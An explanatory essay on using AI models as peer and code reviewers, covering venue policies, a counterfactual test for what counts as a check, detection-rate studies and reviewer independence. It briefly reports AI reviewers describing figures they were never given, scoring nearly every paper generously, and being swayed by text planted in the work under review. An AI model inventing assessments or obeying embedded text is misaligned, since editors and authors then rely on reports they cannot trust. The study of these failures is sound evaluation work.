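# AI Reviewers as Safeguards: Independence, Contestability and Accountability

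## What AI review is and when a second reader counts as a check

In a review, someone who did not write a piece of work reads and judges it before others accept it or rely on it. Scientists call this peer review and programmers call it code review. Until recently, the reviewer in both fields was nearly always a human colleague of the writer. Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now do part of the reviewing. An AI reviewer is an LLM that reviews work, either alone or with tools such as a search engine.

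Submissions have outgrown the supply of reviewers. ICML, one of the largest machine learning conferences, received 6,538 papers in 2023 and 24,661 in 2026 (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026, *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*). Models also help to write the papers. Lu, Luo and Yu (2026), in *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?*, cite an estimate that roughly a quarter of working papers from the National Bureau of Economic Research, an American research organisation, contain at least one passage that a detector classifies as AI-written. They also cite a detector's finding that a model wrote about 21% of the reviews at ICLR 2026, another large machine learning conference, in their entirety. Detectors make mistakes, so these figures are rough, but it is no longer unusual for models to be involved in both writing and reviewing a paper.

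At the large computer vision conference CVPR, for example, at least three reviewers read each paper and list its strengths and weaknesses. The authors get a week to reply. An area chair, a senior researcher who looks after a batch of papers, weighs the reviews and the reply and discusses the case with two other area chairs. The program chairs make the final decision. In a sample rejection from CVPR's training material for reviewers, the reviewer complains that the loss function, the quantity that training minimises, does not account for some categories having far fewer examples than others. The reviewer also complains that the authors claimed to have corrected for this but showed no corrected results.

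Suppose a programmer changes the function that controls which customers can open an invoice. She submits the change as a pull request, a proposal that shows every line she added or removed. A colleague reads it and notices that the function now grants access whenever the account number is missing. He comments on that line, she fixes the error, he approves the change, and it enters the shared program.

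In both cases an author supplied the content and a reviewer raised an objection, which is a claim that something specific in the work is wrong or missing. The author and the reviewer can each be a human or a model. Work that a model produced or helped produce is AI-assisted.

### What a reviewer may do

Reviewers differ in what they can do about a fault they find. Those with the least power can only advise. They state objections, and someone else decides. CVPR's training material tells reviewers, "You provide recommendations, not decisions". Advice stops a fault only if the person who decides reads it, believes it and acts on it.

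Some reviewers can also block work by withholding approval. In many software projects, nobody can merge a change until a named reviewer has approved it, and conference program chairs have the same power over papers. Such a refusal can stop a fault without anyone else's agreement, but a mistaken refusal blocks sound work just as effectively.

Editing is a separate power. A colleague with write access can correct the invoice function himself instead of commenting on it, and a model asked to "review and fix" a document does the same, much faster. The reviewer then becomes an author of the part it changed. One reviewer may hold all of these powers at once, as when a user lets a coding assistant inspect, amend and approve a change, perhaps without noticing how much they have handed over.

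A model's comments can also go only to the author. NeurIPS, a machine learning conference about the size of ICML, offers its authors feedback from a Google tool and bars reviewers and chairs from seeing it. The feedback may well improve a paper, but reviewers and chairs can't use it when deciding whether to accept the paper.

Two other devices get mistaken for reviewers. An automatic test runs a program on a fixed input and compares the output with the answer that somebody wrote down beforehand. It is cheap and it never tires, but it can only find a fault of a sort that its writer anticipated; if nobody wrote a test with a missing account number, every test passes. A reviewer reads the work and can object to something nobody listed. (A reviewer may of course run tests as part of the reading.)

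A detector of AI-written text estimates where a text came from, not whether it is correct, so it can flag a correct proof because a model wrote it and miss a false one written by a human. Detectors are also unreliable at identifying origin. Kim and colleagues cite a trial of five detectors on 50,156 reviews, in which the detectors frequently classed human-written reviews that a model had only polished as AI-written. Conferences that police their reviewers have therefore had people check flagged reviews. ICLR (2025) announced that it would use detectors to triage suspect reviews and then rely on area chairs. ICML's *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026) describes an enforcement drive that avoided generic detectors and had a person verify every flagged case.

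### Where venues allow AI reviewers

Most existing rules cover human reviewers who use a model privately, and few cover a model that reviews in its own right. Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues (2026) read the policies of 111 venues in May 2026 for *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities*. Of 63 conferences on AI and language processing, 32 allowed reviewers some use of AI, 13 prohibited it and 17 had no policy. Medical journals were stricter, with 28 of 48 prohibiting it and 18 allowing some use. Only one venue in each group ran AI review itself, AAAI-26 (the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence) among the conferences and *IEEE Transactions on Medical Imaging* among the journals.

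CVPR has one of the stricter policies: its 2026 guidelines forbid language models in any part of reviewing, though the training material allows a grammar check of a short phrase and background reading on public concepts. CVPR argues that a review must convey the reviewer's own opinion and that chatbots break confidentiality by keeping the conversations. ISCA, a computer architecture conference, bans the tools completely on confidentiality grounds. Its *Guidelines for Use of Generative AI Tools* point out that reviewers are supposed to destroy their copies of a paper, which is hard to enforce once the text has gone into a chatbot. Neither conference argues that models are bad at finding faults, so the bans are little evidence of how well models review. Confidentiality also stops being an obstacle once the venue runs the model itself under a suitable contract.

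AAAI forbids its human reviewers to paste papers into systems that may disclose them, and lets reviewers use tools to improve a review's wording but not to generate its content. Yet it ran its own model on the papers submitted to AAAI-26. The model's reviews were only advisory, and AAAI's *FAQ for the AI Assisted Peer Review Process Pilot Program* (2025) promises authors that the AI review will contain no scores or recommendation.

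In the other official deployment of 2026, NeurIPS is running an experiment in which consenting reviewers handle each paper unassisted, with an open-ended model built into the reviewing site, or with a model that comes with more structured guidance. Area chairs then assess the reviews without knowing which condition produced them. Lu and colleagues count this as deployment alongside AAAI's, which is partly fair, but the human still writes the review and uses the model as a tool.

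Some venues take a middle course between banning AI and deploying it, and let reviewers use it under conditions. ICML 2026 assigned each reviewer to one of two policies, a ban or limited help. In Lu and colleagues' comparison, *Contemporary Accounting Research* does not let reviewers use a model even to tidy the language of a finished report, while the *Journal of Finance* allows help with drafting if the referee checks the facts. Lu and colleagues observe that finance, accounting and economics journals that permit AI allow it for clerical work and leave the assessment to the referee. *Econometrica* follows this pattern for its referees, but the journal itself uses an AI tool to check conditionally accepted papers for technical and expository problems.

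Rules for 2027 conferences differ on how much reviewers may use AI. WACV, a smaller computer vision conference, puts model-generated reviews in the same class as one-sentence reviews, and its chairs may reject every paper on which the offending reviewer is an author. ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for writing reviews or meta reviews* permits limited help, but a reviewer who uses a model to write or edit any part of a review must also submit their original assessment in their own words and their exchanges with the model. A substantial mismatch between the original and the final review counts as misrepresentation. The *Policy for AI in Reviewing* of QIP, a quantum information conference, lets reviewers rely on a model's analysis of a paper if they verify it independently, disclose it, and still read and judge the paper themselves.

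### The counterfactual test

None of these rules settles whether a given review protects anybody. A review counts as a check if the reviewer would have changed the outcome had the work contained a serious fault, either because the work is stopped or because the author fixes the fault first.

Whether a review is a check depends on what would have happened if the work had contained an error, so a review that ends in approval can still be a check. A colleague who approves a correct invoice function after reading it carefully would have noticed if the account number had been missing. By the same reasoning, excellent advice that nobody reads is not a check. *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (Verma, 2026) reports that about one in seven of the AAAI-26 committee members and chairs who answered a survey said the AI review had changed their evaluation.

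A reviewer who approves everything is not a check, because faulty work fares the same as it would without the reviewer. Some models have come close to this. Verma and his colleagues asked six OpenAI models to review 137 manuscripts from a 2017 language processing conference, using the conference's own reviewer guidelines. Four of the models accepted nearly all of them, and the other two, o3 and GPT-5, accepted nearly two-thirds. The conference had accepted less than a quarter. The models dated from 2024 and 2025 and worked from plain instructions with no target acceptance rate, so the result is more a warning about that set-up than a measurement of current systems. It also covers only verdicts. A model that always recommends acceptance could still list a real fault in its review, which would be useful to an editor who read it.

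A reviewer who decides by coin toss should not count as a check, because its decisions don't depend on whether a paper is faulty. It meets a loose reading of the definition only because it stops half of all faulty papers. Suppose 20 of 100 papers have a serious fault. The coin lets through about 50, about 10 of them faulty, so a reader of the accepted papers faces the same 20% risk as before. A reviewer who stops 14 of the 20 faulty papers and 8 of the 80 sound ones lets through 78, of which 6, or about 8%, are faulty. Let $f$ be the chance that a reviewer stops a faulty paper and $s$ the chance that it stops a sound one. A check needs $f > s$, but the approver has $f = s = 0$ and the coin has $f = s = 1/2$.

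On this reading generosity is a smaller defect than it looks. Fichtl and colleagues had models score 50 papers submitted to ICLR 2026. Llama 4 Scout, an open model from Meta, gave accepted papers 8.00 on average and rejected ones 8.03. GPT-5 was generous too, but it gave 7.29 to the accepted papers and 6.41 to the rejected ones, and an editor could correct for that by raising the bar. No bar would help with Llama's scores. (Rejection is only a rough stand-in for a serious fault. The human reviewers' wider gap, 5.18 against 3.65, partly reflects the fact that their own scores fed the decisions.)

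The test has a different problem when there are several reviewers. If three people would each have caught the fault, removing any one of them changes nothing, so the test seems to show that none of them was a check. It makes more sense to apply the test to the whole panel and then ask separately what one more reader would add. An extra reader adds little if it catches only what the others already catch.

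The last case is a reviewer that silently repairs the faults it finds. It corrects the faulty invoice function and tells nobody. By the counterfactual test, this is an effective check on the author. But the repaired lines are new content, so the reviewer is now also an author, and the test applies to its work too. If the repair had introduced a fault into a program that was correct before, which programmers call a regression, no reviewer would have stopped it, because nobody else knew there was a change to read. And since the reviewer raised no objection, the programmer cannot dispute its judgement or learn from it.

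### The argument for AI reviewers as safeguards

A single review can be a check, but a safeguard is a more durable arrangement that people can rely on without redoing the reading themselves. The argument that AI reviewers can be safeguards needs five premises.

1. The reviewer finds faults that the author missed.
2. The reviewer's mistakes are not the author's mistakes.
3. Others can verify the reviewer's objections.
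4. Someone can overturn a mistaken verdict.
5. Someone answers for the result.

If all five hold, those who use the work have good reason to trust it more for having gone through an AI reviewer.

Premise 1 is about the detection rate, the share of real faults that a reviewer reports. Raising it tends to produce more false objections, which are complaints about things that are sound. Premise 2 is about independence, which a good detection rate does not guarantee. Suppose a reviewer catches four faults in five on a broad test set, and an author leaves serious faults in 10 papers out of 100. One would expect about 2 of those 10 to get through review with their faults undetected. But if this author makes the kind of fault that the reviewer misses, all 10 may get through. This is an obvious worry when the same model wrote the work and reviews it.

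The remaining premises concern what happens when the reviewer objects. An objection is inspectable if a third party can confirm or refute it from what it states and cites. CVPR's training material contrasts the bare remark "This theorem is false" with a comment that names the doubtful assumption and supplies a counterexample. An editor can check the second comment but can only obey or ignore the first. Premise 4 requires contestability, meaning that a person affected by the verdict can challenge it before someone with the power to change it. How much this matters depends on the reviewer's power. If a model only advises, its mistaken objections do harm only when a human adopts them, but a model that can withhold approval needs a working route of appeal from the first day.

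Premise 5 requires accountability, which means someone must explain the decision to others, who can question it and impose consequences. CVPR, WACV and ICLR can all threaten to reject a careless reviewer's own papers. That works because the reviewer is a researcher who also submits papers. A venue that runs the model itself has to find someone else to hold accountable.

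## Whether human and AI reviewers find the errors that matter

### What human reviewers catch

An AI reviewer's detection rate means little without a human rate to compare it with. The usual way to measure the human rate is to plant errors in a paper, send it to reviewers and count how many they report. Schroter and colleagues did this in a trial published in 2008 in the *Journal of the Royal Society of Medicine*. They took three published reports of randomised controlled trials (medical experiments that assign patients to treatments by chance), removed anything that identified the authors, and added nine major errors. *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials* reports that 607 reviewers caught an average of 2.6 of the nine errors. *Keep calm and carry on*, an article on the failings of academic publishing, reports averages of 2.58 to 3.0 for the individual papers,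 each read by between 418 and 522 reviewers for the *BMJ*, a medical journal.

A typical reviewer caught about 30% of the major errors. That probably understates what the reviewers noticed, because someone who has found three good reasons to reject a paper may not bother to write down a fourth. But a real paper may contain only one serious error. If each reviewer has a 30% chance of catching it, three reviewers working independently will all miss it about a third of the time ($0.7^3 \approx 0.34$). The actual chance that all three miss it is higher, because some errors are hard for everybody.

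Reviewers do no better at finding faults that nobody planted. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study in which peer reviewers found only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in a set of randomised trials. These deficiencies are omissions from the report and not necessarily mistakes in the trial itself, but readers need the missing details to judge the trial.

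### Why matching human verdicts shows little

Many evaluations of AI reviewers measure whether the model's recommendation matches the human decision, not whether the model finds errors. That would be a good test only if human decisions were stable. NeurIPS tested this in 2014 and 2021 by sending roughly 10% of its submissions to two separate committees. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) report in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* that when one committee accepted a paper, the other turned it down about half the time (49.5% in 2014 and 50.6% in 2021). The committees disagreed on about 26% of all the papers they both reviewed in 2014 and 23% in 2021.

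The two sets of figures are consistent. If each committee accepts 25 of 100 papers and half of each list is missing from the other, then 12 or 13 papers appear only on the first list and 12 or 13 only on the second, for a total of about 25 disagreements. Committees choosing 25 papers at random would have rejected about 75% of each other's choices. The real committees rejected about half, which is better than chance but still leaves the outcome for a borderline paper quite uncertain.

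A model that rejects every paper would agree with either committee on about 75 papers in 100, which is as often as the committees agree with each other. Someone who measured only raw agreement would conclude that this model reviews as well as a NeurIPS committee. A statistic that corrects for chance agreement would show that the model does no better than chance, but it can't remove the noise from the human decisions.

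Measuring agreement also leaves out the reviewers' reasons. Two reviewers can both recommend rejection, one because they found a broken proof and the other because they misread a table. Acceptance decisions depend partly on how interesting the committee finds the paper, so a model could match them fairly well by learning what committees like, without being able to find errors.

### Rating the criticisms one by one

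Kim, Yoon and colleagues therefore ignored verdicts and had 45 scientists rate each criticism separately. The scientists spent 469 hours on 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals, mostly *Nature Communications*. The papers covered the physical, biological and health sciences, and each had public human reviews and a public copy of the pre-review manuscript, so the humans and the models reviewed the same text.

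The AI reviewers were GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, leading models of late 2025 from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Each ran as an agent, meaning it could take many steps and use tools to open the supplementary files, run the authors' code and search the web. The researchers blocked the publisher's sites so the models couldn't look up the published paper or its reviews. Each model could make at most five criticisms per paper and had to support them with quotations. In the prompt, the researchers told the models to leave out minor issues and warned that experts would check their claims.

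The scientists rated each criticism in three steps:

1. Is the main point correct and clearly stated?
2. If so, is it significant, marginally significant or not significant? A significant criticism is one that would help improve the paper. Typos and matters of style count as marginal.
3. If it is at least marginally significant, does the reviewer give enough evidence for it?

A criticism counts as fully positive if it is correct, gets the top rating for significance and has sufficient evidence. For each paper the scientist also picked the best and worst of the human reviewers, who serve as the two points of comparison. These are the averages per paper:

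| Reviewer | Correct | Significance (0 to 2) | Enough evidence | Fully positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human | 92.3% | 1.39 | 92.2% | 48.2% |
| Lowest-rated human | 79.1% | 1.30 | 89.7% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 97.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 96.5% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 89.5% | 50.2% |

All three models were wrong more often than the top-rated human reviewer but made up for it with more important criticisms. GPT-5.2's lead on the composite score is statistically significant (p = 0.009), while the other two models' leads could easily be due to chance. The result is impressive because the top-rated human was the best of up to three reviewers whom a selective journal had chosen, and the scientist picked that person after reading all the reviews.

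This result measures the quality of criticisms, but a safeguard also needs quantity. The composite is the share of a reviewer's criticisms rated fully positive, which favours short lists. Human reviewers had no limit and averaged 8.8 criticisms each, including typos, which can't count as fully positive. The models averaged 4.2. The top-rated humans received 544 fully positive ratings in total and GPT-5.2 received 259, so an author got about twice as many such criticisms from the best human. When the scientists compared whole reviews, they judged GPT-5.2's to be at least as good as the best human's 48.6% of the time.

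The models' advantage also depends on their ratings for significance, which the scientists agreed about least. A second scientist rated the criticisms of 27 papers, and the two raters agreed 86% of the time on correctness, 88% on evidence and 60% on significance. The rating sheet also identified the AI reviewers as AI, which may have raised or lowered their ratings.

A more basic limit is that journals went on to publish all 82 papers. Few can have had a fault that should have prevented publication, and nobody has a complete list of their faults. The study therefore provides good evidence about false objections, which made up roughly 14% to 18% of the models' criticisms, but much less evidence about the detection rate.

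Kim, Yoon and colleagues come closest to measuring a detection rate when they compare what different reviewers found. Two criticisms counted as similar if they made the same complaint about the same part of the paper, and another model, GPT-5.4, compared 65,704 pairs. One AI reviewer raised 27.1% of the points that a given human reviewer had raised, and a second human raised 25.8%. All three AI reviewers together raised 46.3%. They raised 59.2% of the human points that were fully positive, so a panel of three models would have missed about two in five of the best human criticisms.

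About 26% of the models' criticisms had no human counterpart, and the scientists rated 82% of those as correct and 48% as fully positive. But two criticisms from different models matched 21% of the time, compared with about 3% for two humans, which suggests that different models miss the same problems as well as find the same ones.

The five-criticism limit probably reduced the number of problems the models detected. Kim, Yoon and colleagues built an automatic benchmark from the study, in which a model judges the criticisms in place of the scientists. When they let GPT-5.4 give up to 15 criticisms instead of five, it raised 42% of the good points that humans had made, up from 27%, and about 95% of its own criticisms still passed. The 95% figure is doubtful because the automatic judge passed 89% of GPT-5.2's criticisms on this benchmark, whereas the scientists had passed 60% in the original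 study.

### Where the models go wrong

The scientists' written comments explain many of the bad criticisms. Kim, Yoon and colleagues sorted 260 complaints about the AI reviewers into 16 recurring weaknesses, and five of these account for almost three-quarters of the complaints:

- ignorance of what a field treats as normal (54 comments)
- harsh or unrealistic demands (46)
- claims that something is missing when the paper contains it (37)
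- repetition of what the other AI reviewers said (28)
- vague or long-winded criticism with no clear recommendation (24)

In an example of the first weakness, GPT-5.2's review criticised a particle physics paper for not documenting its analysis well enough for outsiders to reproduce it. The expert agreed that the details were absent but called the criticism irrelevant, because research groups at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, keep such material internal and nobody expects them to publish it. The criticism was useless as advice to these authors, but it may still have been fair, since outsiders are sometimes right about a field's habits and a scientist from that field is not the most neutral judge of such criticism.

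The third weakness, which is worse, is that AI reviewers can overlook what a paper contains. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote that a paper on air pollution in China had failed to correct a known bias in climate models, although the paper devoted an equation and several lines of text to that correction. Kim, Yoon and colleagues attribute such mistakes to agents losing details when they have read more than they can hold and summarise the earlier parts.

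The AI reviewers' strengths come mostly from diligence. Of 132 favourable comments, 45 praised the models' scrutiny of statistics and methods, and 28 praised them for reading the source code. In one paper on simulating solids with neural networks, GPT-5.2 compared the main equation with the algorithm and the released code and found that a reader could not tell which version the authors had run. No other reviewer caught this. The expert was impressed and admitted to not checking code regularly because it takes too long.

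### Planted errors and the 2026 audit

*Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (Alharbi, 2026), an audit that appeared in August, reports much bleaker results. Alharbi had two models review 165 papers submitted to ICLR 2026 and planted 145 errors in 55 of them. Some errors changed a number in the abstract so that it contradicted the results. Others reversed a conclusion or a trend, or misdescribed a figure. Alharbi left the contradicting evidence in place so that a careful reader could find every error.

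The models found 12.1% of the errors when given an ordinary request for a review, and they never detected a reversed trend. Adding one instruction to cross-check numbers, figures and references raised the share of errors found to 22.2%. When the models were given the figures, they detected errors less well and gave higher scores. Half of the reviews written from text alone described figures that the model had not received, although the review form's instructions were to write "not assessable" in that case.

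The models' scores also barely distinguished weak papers from strong ones. Human reviewers had given the clear rejections 3.4 on average, the borderline papers 5.4 and the clear acceptances 6.8. Working from text alone, the models gave every group between 7.0 and 7.2. Alharbi also asked one of the models to act as editor, and its decisions matched the conference's 60.6% of the time. A rule that accepted any paper with an average score of at least 6 did equally well. That rule accepts almost every paper when scores are this high, so the 60.6% may reflect little more than the share of accepted papers in the sample.

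In the audit, attaching prestigious or obscure institutions to a paper changed neither the AI scores nor the error detection rate. Human reviewers are much more influenced by prestige. Lu and colleagues cite a field experiment in which 65% of reviewers recommended rejecting a finance paper under an unknown author's name, but only 23% did so under a Nobel laureate's. The AI result is less reassuring than it seems, because a reviewer that gives everything a 7 and misses most errors has little scrutiny to relax for a famous author.

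The audit used Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, two models that anyone can download and run. Both are older and weaker than the models in the *Nature* study, and neither had tools. The AAAI-26 pilot gives a fairer picture of what a well-built system can do.

### How the AAAI-26 system worked

Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, describe how AAAI produced one AI review for each of 22,977 papers in less than a day, for under a dollar per paper. They built and ran the system, and OpenAI donated the use of its models, so they are not neutral judges of it.

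After converting the paper to plain text, the system examined five things in turn: story (how the paper frames its problem and claims), presentation, evaluations, correctness, and significance. It could run code to check the evaluations and correctness, and search the web for earlier work to assess significance. It then drafted a review, criticised the draft for unsupported claims and inconsistencies with the paper, and revised it. Another automatic check looked for problems such as revealed author identities, and a person inspected the critical cases.

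To test the system, the team had a model insert 783 faults into papers that the previous year's conference had accepted. A single prompt with no stages found 43% of the faults, and the full system found 64%. Detection rose from 35% to 67% for faults in the story and from 61% to 76% for faults in correctness. Faults in significance remained the hardest to detect, at 45%. The stage devoted to significance had found 53% of these, but the system left some out when it compiled the final review.

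| Reviewer | Planted faults | Share found |
|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers for the *BMJ* | Major errors in three medical trials | 29–33% |
| Two open models, ordinary prompt | 145 errors in ICLR 2026 papers | 12% |
| Same models, told to cross-check | Same errors | 22% |
| AAAI-26 baseline, single prompt | 783 faults in AAAI-25 papers | 43% |
| AAAI-26 full system | Same faults | 64% |

This table supports comparisons within a study but not a ranking across studies, because no humans reviewed the ICLR or AAAI papers with the planted faults and no model reviewed the medical trials. Within studies, instructions mattered a great deal. A request to cross-check nearly doubled the detection rate in the audit, and the staged review added 21 percentage points at AAAI.

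Instructions don't explain the whole gap, since AI reviewers given ordinary prompts found 12% of the errors in one study and 43% in the other. Better models probably account for much of the difference, and the type of error for some of it. In the audit, Pixtral-Large found about 70% of the invalid statistical claims but missed most of the altered numbers, and Qwen found almost none of the altered numbers. The overall detection rate therefore depends on the mix of errors tested.

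Neither benchmark counts false objections, so a reviewer that complained about every sentence would find every planted fault even though its reviews would be worthless. The *Nature* study measures whether criticisms are good, but it has no list of known faults and so can't measure how many reviewers miss. The two kinds of study therefore disagree less than their headline results suggest, because a model can make five mostly sound criticisms of a paper and still miss the altered number in the abstract.

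### What the AAAI-26 survey can show

AAAI also surveyed the people who received the reviews and got 5,834 responses, 2,009 about AI reviews and 3,825 about human ones. Respondents rated statements on a scale from −2 to 2. AI reviews were rated better than human ones on six of nine criteria, with the largest advantages in identifying technical errors (0.67 points) and raising points the respondent had not considered (0.61). They were rated worse on overemphasising minor issues (by 0.38 points), making technical errors of their own (0.22) and giving unhelpful suggestions (0.11).

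About 47% of committee members agreed that the AI review had raised concerns a human would have struggled to catch, and 49% agreed that it had overlooked points a human would probably have caught. Only 13.8% (Verma's one in seven) said it had changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper, while 55.6% said it had not.

The 13.8% is the survey's most relevant number for the counterfactual test. It isn't obviously low. Most papers don't contain a serious fault that the human reviewers missed, so even an excellent extra reviewer should leave most evaluations unchanged. But respondents weren't asked whether the change was an improvement, so a committee member who believed a false objection would also have answered yes.

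No one knows how the respondents differ from those who did not respond. AAAI-26 had over 28,000 committee members, who returned 1,434 responses about AI reviews. People with strong feelings about AI in either direction may have been more likely to answer, and Biswas and colleagues acknowledge this self-selection. A larger sample of the same kind of volunteer would have the same bias.

A further problem with comparing the AI and human reviews is that authors supplied 65% of the ratings of human reviews but only 29% of the ratings of AI reviews. The human reviews came with scores that could get the authors' papers rejected, whereas the AI reviews carried no scores, so authors may well have rated the AI reviews more generously. Consistent with this, the preference for AI reviews was weaker among committee members than among authors.

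The survey measured opinions, so even a perfectly representative one could not have shown whether the AI reviews kept faulty papers out of the conference. To test that, AAAI would have had to withhold the AI review from a random group of papers and compare the outcomes. There is no such group, because every paper in full review received an AI review.

### Correctness and importance

Many of the written comments from AAAI-26 were complaints about poor judgments of novelty and significance in the AI reviews. Lu and colleagues found something similar in finance. They had GPT-4o score papers from 2024 conferences for originality, significance, correctness and exposition, and checked which papers appeared in one of the top three finance journals within two years. The model's training data ended before the conferences, and most of its replies to questions about what happened to the papers were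 some form of "I don't know."

Papers with a correctness score one standard deviation higher had roughly twice the odds of publication, and a higher exposition score made about the same difference. The originality and significance scores did not predict publication. Giving the model a well-known guide to refereeing, which stresses importance, did not help. GPT-5 showed a similar pattern. Lu and colleagues conclude that models can check whether research is correct but cannot judge its importance.

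The study shows only that the correctness score predicts publication, because nobody checked whether the papers were right. Only 18 of the 276 finance papers reached a top journal, so the estimates have wide margins of error. For GPT-5, a significance score one standard deviation higher went with about 50% higher odds of publication. The 95% interval implied by the reported statistics runs from a modest decrease to more than a doubling, and it overlaps heavily with the interval for correctness. The accounting sample, with five publications among 41 papers, is too small to be conclusive. The papers had already passed a selective conference, so the least important work may never have entered the sample.

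This is compatible with the *Nature* study, in which the models' criticisms were more significant than the humans', because "significant" means different things in the two studies. The scientists asked whether fixing a problem would improve the paper, and Lu and colleagues asked whether the paper mattered to its field. A reviewer can be good at judging the first and poor at judging the second. A missing control experiment is visible in the manuscript, but judging whether anybody needed the result requires knowing what researchers in the field already have and want.

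### What the experts saw

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on the central questions of two unpublished NeurIPS submissions. Each question went to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, which had six days and $3,000 of model use to write its own paper. The first question concerned the personas that language models adopt, and the second concerned how to detect when data in tables has shifted away from what a model was built for. Researchers who had written the original submissions, and so already knew the questions well, reviewed the agents' papers as they would for a conference. They gave the first paper 2 out of 6 and the second 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

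The second paper tested a handful of possible signals, found that none worked, and concluded that no useful signal existed. Viet Nguyen, who had spent months on the same question, called this "a huge leap". He also named the earlier papers whose work the agent had largely repeated. David Africa, who reviewed the persona paper, objected that the agent seemed to have hand-picked the traits it studied and that its main measure might be circular.

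A general reviewer could have caught some of this, and an AI reviewer did. A copy of the model that saw only the finished paper pointed out that six failed statistics don't establish that nothing works, and called the persona traits hand-picked. But it said only that the result largely confirmed what people already believed, while Nguyen could say whose earlier results it confirmed. His objection takes detailed knowledge of a small literature, which a conference reviewer with a few hours and a loosely matched specialty may not have.

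The experts also put the fatal faults first, whereas the AI reviews listed the same faults among many minor ones. The experts rejected the work emphatically, while the AI reviews mostly recommended a weak rejection. The agent then treated every fault as equally important. Through repeated revisions it added caveats and narrowed its claims, but it never replaced the weak data or started again. As a result, the AI reviews did not act as a check on the research, even though they had detected the fatal faults.

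The experts knew that a model had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues released the reviews and logs so that others can judge for themselves, but two papers are a small sample.

The experiment also doesn't show how well the AI reviewers can tell good papers from bad ones. The agent's own reviewer never recommended acceptance, but both papers deserved rejection, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have done the same. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, one of the outside tools the agent consulted, recommended accepting early drafts, and the agent cited that verdict in its final report. Testing whether the stricter reviewers recognise good work would require giving them a good paper.

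## Whether the reviewer shares the author's blind spots

The people who use a piece of work depend on how well the reviewer does on the faults its author made, which may be harder for this reviewer to see than those in a test set. If the author fixes everything the reviewer correctly reports, the chance that an item reaches its users with a fault is

$$P(\text{fault survives}) = P(\text{author errs}) \times P(\text{reviewer misses it} \mid \text{author made it})$$

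The bar means "given that". An experiment with planted faults measures the last term only if the reviewer finds the planted faults about as hard to notice as the author's own.

### What shared blind spots cost

Suppose an author makes 1,000 changes to a program and 100 of them are faulty. The reviewer caught 80% of the faults in a benchmark, and it objects to 5% of sound changes. If the benchmark is a good guide, the reviewer will catch 80 of the 100 faults and object to 45 of the 900 sound changes. But if the reviewer shares some of the author's blind spots, it may catch only 40 of the faults.

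| | Benchmark is a good guide | Shared blind spots |
|---|---|---|
| Faults caught | 80 | 40 |
| Faults that survive | 20 | 60 |
| False objections | 45 of 125 (36%) | 45 of 85 (53%) |
| Faulty share of approved changes | 2.3% | 6.6% |

Three times as many faults get past the reviewer, and more than half of its objections are now false, so programmers may stop reading them. Checking the objections would show that they have become less reliable, but it wouldn't reveal the 40 extra faults. A manager who only counted objections might even conclude that the author had improved, because the reviewer objects to 85 changes instead of 125.

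Planted faults can be a poor guide to how well a reviewer catches real errors, because someone inserted them deliberately. In the AAAI-26 test, a model inserted the faults on instruction, so they were all faults that a model could describe as mistakes. An author's real errors are ones the author did not recognise, and they have often survived some checking already. A reviewer with the same gaps in knowledge will tend to miss them too.

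Even if the author and the reviewer have nothing in common except the task, the miss rate can also rise because both do worse on hard changes. Suppose half of the 1,000 changes are easy and half are hard, and the author makes 10 errors on the easy ones and 90 on the hard ones. The reviewer misses 10% of faults in easy changes and 30% in hard ones. The miss rate would be 20% on a benchmark with as many faults in easy changes as in hard ones, but about 28 of this author's 100 errors would be expected to survive review (1 easy and 27 hard). A new reviewer that struggled just as much with hard changes would not help, but a more capable one would.

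### What a reviewer can be independent of

A reviewer has independence of context if it has not seen the conversation in which the author produced the work. That conversation contains the author's reasons for each decision, and those reasons can make a bad decision look sensible. A new session with the same model provides this independence and takes almost no effort to set up.

Independence of model requires a reviewer trained differently from the author. A human reviewing a model's work is largely independent in this sense. Another company's model is somewhat independent, but the two companies may have trained their models on much of the same text.

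Independence of information means that the reviewer has evidence that did not come through the author. Suppose the programmer who wrote the invoice function misunderstood which customers should have access, and gave the reviewer only her summary of the rule. Many different models, each in a new session, could then approve the function because it matches her summary. A reviewer who asked the accounts department would find the mistake.

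A reviewer has independence of interest if it gains nothing by approving the work. A colleague who needs the change to ship tonight lacks this independence, however different his training is from the author's. A company that sells both the model that writes the code and the model that reviews it arguably lacks it too, since frequent objections make the coding model look bad. A reviewer is also not independent of the author if text placed in the work can sway it, and Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* that current models still have this problem.

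### Twenty-seven programs that failed together

Software engineers faced the problem of shared mistakes long before language models. In N-version programming, several programmers write the same program separately, a computer runs all the versions, and the system uses the majority answer. If the versions fail independently, two will rarely fail on the same input, so the majority answer will be far more reliable than any single version's.

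In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine wrote 27 programs from one specification, without discussing the work with each other. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile, and had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more inputs and compared the results with those of a program that had already been through several million tests.

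The programs were very good individually. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But on 1,255 inputs, at least two programs failed together. If the failures had been independent, there would have been about 126 such inputs, according to the test statistic that Knight and Leveson report. On two inputs, eight programs failed.

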